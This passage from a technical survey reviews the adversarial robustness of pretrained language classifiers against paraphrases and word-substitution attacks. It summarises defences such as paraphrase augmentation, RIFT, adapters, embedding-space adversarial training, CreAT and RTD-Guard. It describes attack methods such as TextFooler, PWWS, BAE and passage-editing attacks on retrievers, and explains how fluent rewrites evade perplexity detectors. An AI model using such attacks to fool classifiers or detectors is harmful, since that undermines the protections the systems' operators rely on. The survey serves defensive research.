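*Text-CRS* (2023) extends such proofs to four word-level operations. *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) cites it as a response to earlier methods that did not cover deleting, swapping or inserting words. Proofs for these operations still do not cover free rewriting of a whole sentence. Later work often considers only substitution. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models using copies of the input with some words replaced by similar ones, and *S-GBT* (2026) again limits the attacker to a set of synonyms for each word.

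This explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will withstand paraphrases, but not why it errs on a particular one, since a model can be right on inputs that no proof covers. Larger changes also don't always do more harm. In tests by Schiller and colleagues, back-translation reduced BERT's performance less than two spelling errors did.

### Few phrasings in the training data

Fine-tuning data usually contains each labelled example in only one wording. The model may then associate the label with that wording rather than with its meaning. If so, training on several wordings of each example should reduce errors on paraphrases, and in most experiments it does.

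Iyyer and colleagues got this result with LSTMs, and later work repeats it with other models. *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (2022) generated four paraphrases of every training example, each with a different sentence structure, for three classification tasks. Classifiers trained with these paraphrases failed on significantly fewer paraphrases, but their clean accuracy was slightly lower. *RIFF* (2024) tested language models that had learned from only a few labelled examples, using eight paraphrases of each test input. None of three common tuning methods was robust, but adding paraphrases during training helped all three. *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019) found that reworded SQuAD questions significantly lowered the scores of several leading models, and proposed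 retraining on automatically generated questions.

Added paraphrases have to differ enough from the originals. Iyyer and colleagues found that back-translation did not make their film-review model more robust, and they attribute this to the paraphrases' lack of variety in sentence structure. In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (2024), performance on ordinary test inputs gradually fell as the number of paraphrases per example increased, and was lowest with ten. The paper suggests that the model overfits when it trains on many very similar texts. Such a model could still be more consistent across wordings, which these scores don't measure.

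Srikanth and colleagues found a result that seems to contradict the explanation: when they fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on between 1% and 100% of the training examples for their reasoning problems, consistency across paraphrases fell as the number of examples rose. Consistency was high with the smallest training sets only because those models returned the same label for every input. As the models learned finer distinctions, they gave some paraphrases of the same problem different labels. The experiment also varied only the number of examples and didn't try adding more wordings of each one.

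They also tested whether cue words caused the inconsistency, since a model that relies on a cue should fail when a paraphrase removes it. They trained a second RoBERTa on only the new fact in each problem, without the scene or conclusion, and used it to separate problems that probably contained a cue from those that probably didn't. For problems about described scenes, the full model's consistency was 91.4% with a likely cue and 84.0% without one. The figures were 87.4% and 86.5% for everyday events, and 90.9% and 93.5% for social norms. Such cues therefore can't explain all the inconsistency.

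The task-specific layer cannot explain these errors either, because the models that Elazar and colleagues tested on facts had no such layer. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports the same weakness in two general-purpose language models with about seven billion weights each, whose accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when science questions were reworded.

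### Fluent rewrites and detectors

An operator may try to catch altered text before it gets to the model. A common method uses a language model to calculate perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

The operator rejects texts whose perplexity is above some threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This film is good", which has a perplexity of about 137 under GPT-2. Changing the last word to "goodd" preserves the meaning but raises the perplexity to 1,045, while changing it to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity only to 237. With a threshold of 500, the operator would reject the harmless typo and accept the other two sentences.

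Word substitution often leaves traces, such as the rare words that Hauser and colleagues found in TextFooler's output, whereas a good paraphrase uses ordinary words in an ordinary order. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested two perplexity detectors on natural-sounding altered texts and found that both struggled, because the texts scored close to unaltered ones. Fluency thus helps explain why errors on paraphrases go unnoticed, but not why the model makes them, since a fluent sentence should, if anything, be easier for a pretrained encoder than a garbled one.

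### What happened when researchers changed the suspected cause

The best way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and count errors on paraphrases. One explanation is that the training data contains too few phrasings. In several tests, adding more phrasings reduced the errors, but the paraphrases were generated automatically, often with the same generator for training and testing.

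The evidence that the pretraining objective causes these errors is weaker. Elazar and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining with an extra penalty whenever two wordings of a fact gave different probabilities for the possible answers. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others, where consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%. The same training without the penalty raised it to 60.9%. When they fine-tuned the penalised model on SQuAD, it did no better than ordinary BERT on Gan and Ng's reworded questions. The improvement may have been too small or too specific to facts, or fine-tuning may have erased it. The objective therefore remains a plausible cause of inconsistency in the encoder, but its contribution to errors after fine-tuning is unproven.

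Shi and colleagues changed how word vectors shift but did not measure whether this reduced errors on paraphrases. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) tested a different change to how BERT handles embeddings, and did measure its effect on paraphrases. F1 rose by only 1.0 on Gan and Ng's ordinary paraphrases. It rose by 4.2 on their other set, which rewords questions using words found near a wrong answer, and by about 4 on decoy sentences. The method seems to help more against misleading word overlap than against rewording itself.

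Paraphrases may cause errors because they change so many words at once, but this is still conjecture. Testing it would require paraphrases of the same sentences that differ in how many words they change but are equally natural and equally faithful to the original. Explanations for newer language models are also tentative. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests that different wordings lead to different regions of a model's vector space and trigger different learned associations, but presents this only as a likely explanation.

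## How fine-tuning and adversarial training change the benefit

Two models that start from the same pretrained weights can differ a lot in robustness, depending on how developers use those weights. Tu and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning helped BERT on HANS, but fine-tuning may have erased the consistency across wordings that Elazar and colleagues had trained into BERT.

### Whether fine-tuning overwrites useful features

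Pretraining may give an encoder general features that resist small changes in wording. The usual fine-tuning objective doesn't reward the encoder for keeping those features, so it can lose them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial training makes this problem worse. Altered texts are unlike the pretraining text, so the weights have to change more to handle them, and training also takes several times as many steps.

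On IMDB, Dong and colleagues found that the model's weights moved steadily away from their pretrained values during adversarial fine-tuning, and moved further when the objective emphasized robustness more. This is weak evidence of forgetting, since weights can change without losing useful features. They also call distance between weights an imperfect proxy for change in what a network computes.

Their remedy, robust informative fine-tuning (RIFT), keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder for reference. If $S$ stands for the features of the encoder in training, $T$ for those of the frozen copy and $Y$ for the label, the aim is to maximise

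$$I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T \mid Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second rewards features that still reveal what the original encoder computed, beyond what the label already gives away. Neither term is easy to calculate, so RIFT minimises a substitute:

$$-\log q(y \mid x) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big) + \alpha L_{info}$$

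Here $q$ gives the model's predicted probabilities, and $\hat{x}$ is the altered version of $x$ that changes them most. The KL term measures that change. For a batch of $N$ texts with the same label, and leaving out a constant,

$$L_{info} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{f(\hat{s}_i, t_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(\hat{s}_i, t_j)}}$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ holds the new features of altered text $i$, $t_i$ holds the original encoder's features of the unaltered text, and $f$ is a learned similarity score. The loss is low when each altered text matches its own original better than it matches the other texts.

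Dong and colleagues ran a genetic attack and PWWS on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. The table gives accuracy under the genetic attack first, then under PWWS.

| Data and encoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 38.1% / 40.7% | 74.8% / 68.3% | 77.2% / 70.1% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 42.1% / 45.6% | 70.3% / 63.3% | 73.5% / 66.3% |
| SNLI, BERT | 40.1% / 19.4% | 75.7% / 72.9% | 77.5% / 74.3% |
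| SNLI, RoBERTa | 43.4% / 20.4% | 82.6% / 79.9% | 83.5% / 81.1% |

Adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 60 points, and RIFT added only 0.9 to 3.2 more. Forgetting therefore seems to be a small part of the problem, unless RIFT recovers only a fraction of what the encoder loses. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights, a simpler method, lowered accuracy in six of the eight tests, which again suggests that distance is a poor measure of forgetting.

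The gains came with lower accuracy on ordinary text. BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB was 78.3% with RIFT, whereas ordinary BERT scored 90.9% in Jin and colleagues' experiments. RoBERTa did better than BERT on IMDB after ordinary fine-tuning but worse after adversarial fine-tuning, so testing ordinarily fine-tuned models may not show which encoder is the better starting point for a defence.

*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also uses mutual information, but partly for the opposite purpose. One of its two added terms removes noisy information about the input from the features, and the other strengthens the link between stable words and the representation of the whole text.

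### Freezing the encoder

A developer can rule out overwriting by freezing the pretrained weights and training small added layers, called adapters. Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, describe the result as

$$h_{adapted} = h_{original} + f_{adapter}(x)$$

so the original features remain and the adapter supplies a correction. A typical adapter adds 3.6% to the number of weights. Han and colleagues first trained the adapters to predict masked words in the task's own text, then trained them on the labels. They did the same with an ordinary BERT, updating all its weights, and ran PWWS against both on SST-2.

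The attack succeeded less often against the version with adapters. Han and colleagues show the rates only in a graph, and the comparison covers one attack and one dataset. They suggest that updating every weight lets the model overfit, so a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Adapters didn't reduce clean accuracy, which was 92.8%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary fine-tuning without the masked-word stage.

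*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* reports higher attack success rates against models with frozen pretrained weights than against fully fine-tuned ones. The study fully fine-tuned seven models, including BERT and RoBERTa, to detect three kinds of biased text, and trained three larger models with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns small matrices that adjust their effect. Averaged over the three datasets and two word-substitution attacks, success rates were 40.5% to 49.2% against the fully fine-tuned models and 49.5% to 55.9% against the LoRA models. The groups differ in size and partly in architecture, so this doesn't show that LoRA reduces robustness, but freezing the weights didn't guarantee it.

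The same study found that first fine-tuning models on a related dataset often made them easier to fool. Attacks succeeded more often in 92% of the comparisons for BERT and 100% for RoBERTa, but in only 42% for Phi-2 and 58% for Gemma, two of the models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA may explain the difference because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. Model size may also contribute, since the larger fully fine-tuned models showed fewer increases than the smaller ones.

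*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning to both noise and attacks. In the paper's own tests, such methods remained fragile when labels were scarce. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, some models with frozen encoders lost more than half their accuracy on text with swapped words.

Freezing has a clearer advantage when a developer combines models. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, trained one RoBERTa on clean text and another on altered text, then averaged their weights. The averaged model scored 77.1% on clean text and 59.8% under word-level attacks. Averaging two adapters on one frozen encoder gave 90.6% and 66.7%, presumably because the shared encoder kept the two models compatible. Their full method chooses the mixture for each input, relying more on the altered-text adapter when the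 clean-text one is uncertain. It scored 91.6% and 71.4%.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training needs harmful inputs at every step, and searching for harmful words is slow. A common shortcut is to alter the embeddings instead. If $e(x)$ is the list of input vectors for a text $x$ with label $y$, and $L$ is the model's loss, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(e(x) + \delta;\, \theta, y\big) \Big]$$

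The inner part finds the worst change $\delta$ within a small radius $\epsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that point. For small changes, the loss rises by about $g^\top \delta$, where $g$ is its gradient with respect to the embeddings. The worst $\delta$ therefore points along the gradient:

$$\delta^* = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad L\big(e(x)+\delta^*\big) \approx L\big(e(x)\big) + \epsilon \lVert g \rVert$$

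Cohen and colleagues use this approximation to explain why random noise is a poor substitute. A random step in $D$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it typically changes the loss by only about $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert / \sqrt{D}$. A 20-token text in the smaller BERT has $20 \times 768 = 15{,}360$ input dimensions, so the worst step has about 124 times the effect of a typical random step of equal length.

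The drawback of this shortcut is that $e(x) + \delta^*$ usually matches no text. BERT's vocabulary supplies only 30,000 token vectors in a 768-dimensional space, so a small step from one of them almost always ends between words. A larger radius doesn't solve this, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. Suppose "good" is at $(1, 0)$, "great" at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "bad" at $(0.8, -0.6)$. "Great" is 0.89 from "good", and "bad" is only 0.63 away. A radius of 0.1 covers neither word, so training never includes a real substitution. Increasing the radius to 0.9 covers both, so the model also learns to give "bad" the label of "good".

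Training on points between words can still help if it makes the model's output change slowly over a wider region, but it doesn't guarantee protection against any particular synonym. Dong and colleagues used a region that fits real substitutions better. It consists of weighted mixtures of the vectors of a word's listed substitutes, so it includes every listed synonym and needn't include an antonym whose vector is nearby. Their attacks apparently drew on the same lists, so the training gives less assurance about words outside them.

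The embedding method can also leave the encoder almost unchanged. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the harmful steps moved BERT's output vectors. On film reviews and entailment, the vectors moved considerably, and training on these steps raised clean accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the vectors moved no more than under random noise, although the loss rose sharply. The steps had mainly fooled the newly added output layer, and training on them lowered clean accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%.

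Their alternative, CreAT, searches for a step that disturbs the encoder as well:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; D\big[q,\, p(x+\delta)\big] - \tau \cos\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $x$ stands for the input embeddings, $D$ is the gap between the correct answer $q$ and the model's prediction $p$, $h$ is the encoder's output, and $\tau$ sets how much the search concentrates on the encoder. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary embedding-space training.

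### Making the encoder robust before it sees the labels

Wu and colleagues also used CreAT to continue pretraining, then fine-tuned in the ordinary way, which tests whether robustness built into the pretrained weights survives fine-tuning. The smaller BERT's average score on AdvGLUE's development set was 35.4% without extra pretraining, 36.4% after extra masked-word pretraining and 39.1% after extra pretraining with CreAT. Most of the gain therefore came from adversarial training and survived fine-tuning.

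With CreAT, the larger DeBERTa's AdvGLUE test score rose from 59.1% to 61.1%. CreAT may not account for the whole gain, because the comparison didn't include a model given extra ordinary pretraining. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on sentiment, matching questions and finding answers, but fell on all three entailment tests, by 7 points on one of them. Neither result covers adaptive attacks, because AdvGLUE is a fixed set of texts.

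*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* reports a more demanding test that runs four attacks against each model. Its method changes real words and needs no labels. It replaces words in each text one at a time, choosing replacements that push the encoder's vector for the text as far as possible in a harmful direction. Training then pulls the vectors of the original and altered versions together and pushes those of other texts away. The encoder is then fine-tuned as usual on clean, labelled examples.

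The table shows attack success rates for, in order, ordinary BERT, BERT after this unlabelled stage, and BERT fine-tuned with labelled adversarial training. The adversarial training used the Geometry attack. DBpedia is a set of encyclopedia entries to sort by topic.

| Dataset | Geometry | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.2 / 76.5 / 20.7 | 87.6 / 80.7 / 25.1 | 63.6 / 55.9 / 26.1 | 17.9 / 14.1 / 10.7 |
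| Yelp | 94.6 / 88.6 / 38.8 | 94.3 / 88.2 / 52.4 | 97.0 / 91.1 / 62.7 | 42.1 / 37.8 / 22.2 |
| IMDB | 98.7 / 84.2 / 51.4 | 99.0 / 87.8 / 75.3 | 99.2 / 87.8 / 79.1 | 54.0 / 48.0 / 35.1 |
| DBpedia | 79.6 / 73.6 / 13.9 | 79.3 / 74.5 / 16.5 | 46.7 / 42.6 / 17.7 | 14.3 / 11.6 / 10.9 |

The unlabelled stage lowered the attack success rate by 3 to 15 points in all sixteen tests and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. The pretrained weights can therefore keep some robustness after ordinary fine-tuning. But adversarial training with labels lowered success rates much more in nearly every test, and adding the unlabelled stage to it lowered them by only another 1 to 3 points.

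Much of the benefit also depended on having text from the task itself. Training the IMDB model on unlabelled DBpedia entries lowered TextFooler's success rate from 99.0% to only 95.7%, while training it on film reviews lowered the rate to 87.8%. A much larger general collection of text might do better, but the researchers lacked the computing power to try one.

The benefit of adversarial training depends on how developers generate the altered texts. On AG News, the TextFooler attack succeeded 59.4% of the time after training on a fixed set of altered texts, but 25.1% of the time after training on new ones generated against the current model at every step. This may help explain why Jin and colleagues gained so little from retraining BERT on stored TextFooler examples.

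### Pretrained models as detectors

A pretrained encoder can also protect a classifier from outside. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, learned in pretraining to spot words that another network had swapped into a sentence. Word-substitution attacks leave much the same kind of trace. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, therefore use ELECTRA as a detector without any further training:

1. ELECTRA estimates, for each token, the probability that someone replaced it.
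2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It runs the classifier on both the original and the masked text.
4. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes by more than about 0.3, the detector flags the text.

The last step works because altered texts are often just across a decision boundary. In an ordinary text, the most suspicious tokens tend to be names and rare words, which matter less to the decision.

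Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on three datasets and four attacks against BERT. With its threshold set to flag 10% of clean texts, it caught between 96.3% and 100% of altered ones. A perplexity detector caught 69.5% of TextFooler's texts on AG News and only 23.0% of BAE's, which were written with the help of a language model. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to check 2,444 news stories, while a method that deletes each word in turn took 384.1 seconds.

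A false-alarm rate of 10% may still be too high in practice. If 100 of 1,000 incoming texts are hostile, the detector catches about 98 of them and also flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so nearly half of its alarms are false. The attacks in these tests targeted only BERT. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could also search for replacements that it classifies as natural. The tests didn't cover spelling errors or paraphrases.

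Other systems try to repair the text. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) introduces ADFAR, which trains BERT both to classify a text and to judge whether someone has altered it. If BERT flags the text as altered, ADFAR randomly replaces some words with more common synonyms and classifies the result. The paper compares ADFAR with DISP, which uses one pretrained model to find altered words and another to restore them, and with SAFER, which averages the classifier's answers over randomly reworded copies. The table shows accuracy before and after a TextFooler attack.

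| Defence for BERT | MR | IMDB | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 → 16.9 | 92.4 → 12.4 | 84.0 → 11.3 |
| Adversarial training | 85.6 → 34.6 | 92.2 → 34.2 | 82.3 → 33.4 |
| DISP | 82.0 → 42.2 | 91.7 → 82.0 | 76.3 → 35.1 |
| SAFER | 79.0 → 55.4 | 91.3 → 88.1 | 82.1 → 54.7 |
| ADFAR | 86.6 → 66.0 | 92.8 → 89.2 | 82.6 → 67.8 |

ADFAR did best on all three datasets and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Part of its protection may come from random rewording, which makes the confidence scores that guide TextFooler's search unreliable. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the scores might recover some of the lost information.

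### Training against one attack, facing another

Most of these defences are tested against the kind of attack they were designed to resist. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* also tests defences against other kinds. One of its models is a retriever built on BERT, which scores how well a passage answers a search query. In the editing attacks, the attacker changes an irrelevant passage step by step until it ranks first. In the insertion attack, the attacker adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises. Nearly all the editing attacks succeed within the limit of 512 steps, so the number of steps they take is a better measure of robustness than their success rate.

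| Training of the retriever | Steps needed, simple character and word edits | Steps needed, gradient-guided swaps | Success rate, inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 31.2% |
| On simple edits | 161 | 20.3 | 29.5% |
| On embedding changes | 80.2 | 17.4 | 28.2% |
| On inserted text | 63.8 | 16.0 | 10.2% |
| On paraphrases | 62.0 | 16.1 | 29.6% |
| On all except paraphrases | 163 | 24.2 | 10.4% |

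Training on simple edits more than doubled the number of edits an attacker needed but barely helped against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text protected against inserted sentences but did little against edits. Embedding-space training, which should be the most general, gave only modest protection against either. Training on paraphrases did almost nothing here, but none of these attacks paraphrases a passage, so the result doesn't conflict with evidence that such training reduces errors on paraphrases.

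Transfer was better in one case, where training reward models on inserted text raised the number of simple edits needed for a successful attack from 98 to 163. For the retriever, the combined training gave nearly the best result on every measure and slightly improved ordinary search results. A developer can therefore defend against several kinds of attack at once, but has to anticipate each one.

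### What ordinary pretraining leaves out in a simple model

If robustness has to come from adversarial training, a developer might hope to do that training once, during pretraining. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies this idea in a setting simple enough for proofs. Each task has two classes of points, and the model must classify a new point from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. An input has the form

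$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$$

where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $U$ is a rotation that differs from task to task. An attacker may move the new point by a fixed distance. Without an attack, the best classifier weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, before rotation. With one, the best weights are $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's reach.

In an invented example, two features have means of 1 and 0.2 and variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 20. The second is larger because its feature, though small, is very reliable. With these weights, an attacker who can move a point by 0.54 raises the error from 1.3% to 99.5%. That distance corresponds to $\tau = 1$, for which the best weights are 0.5 and about 0.2. These weights reduce the error under attack to 31%, but raise the error without an attack to 14%.

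Kumano proves that ordinary pretraining leads to the first kind of classifier. Even with unlimited tasks and examples, that classifier's error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by a fixed amount whenever the means involve at least two different variances, as in the example. If all the variances are equal, the two sets of weights point in the same direction and ordinary pretraining is optimal. With enough pretraining tasks, enough examples in the input and enough network layers, adversarial pretraining comes arbitrarily close to the optimum on new tasks.

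This setting is very different from BERT's. The inputs are points in space instead of words, and the attention is linear, without the exponential weighting that BERT uses. The model is pretrained on labelled classification tasks, whereas BERT learns to predict masked words, and the model adapts through examples in its input instead of fine-tuning. All tasks also share the same means and variances. Kumano's experiments with more realistic transformers used images. On one dataset, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The theorem also does not compare pretrained with unpretrained models, so ordinary pretraining could fall short of the best possible robustness and still be much better than no pretraining.
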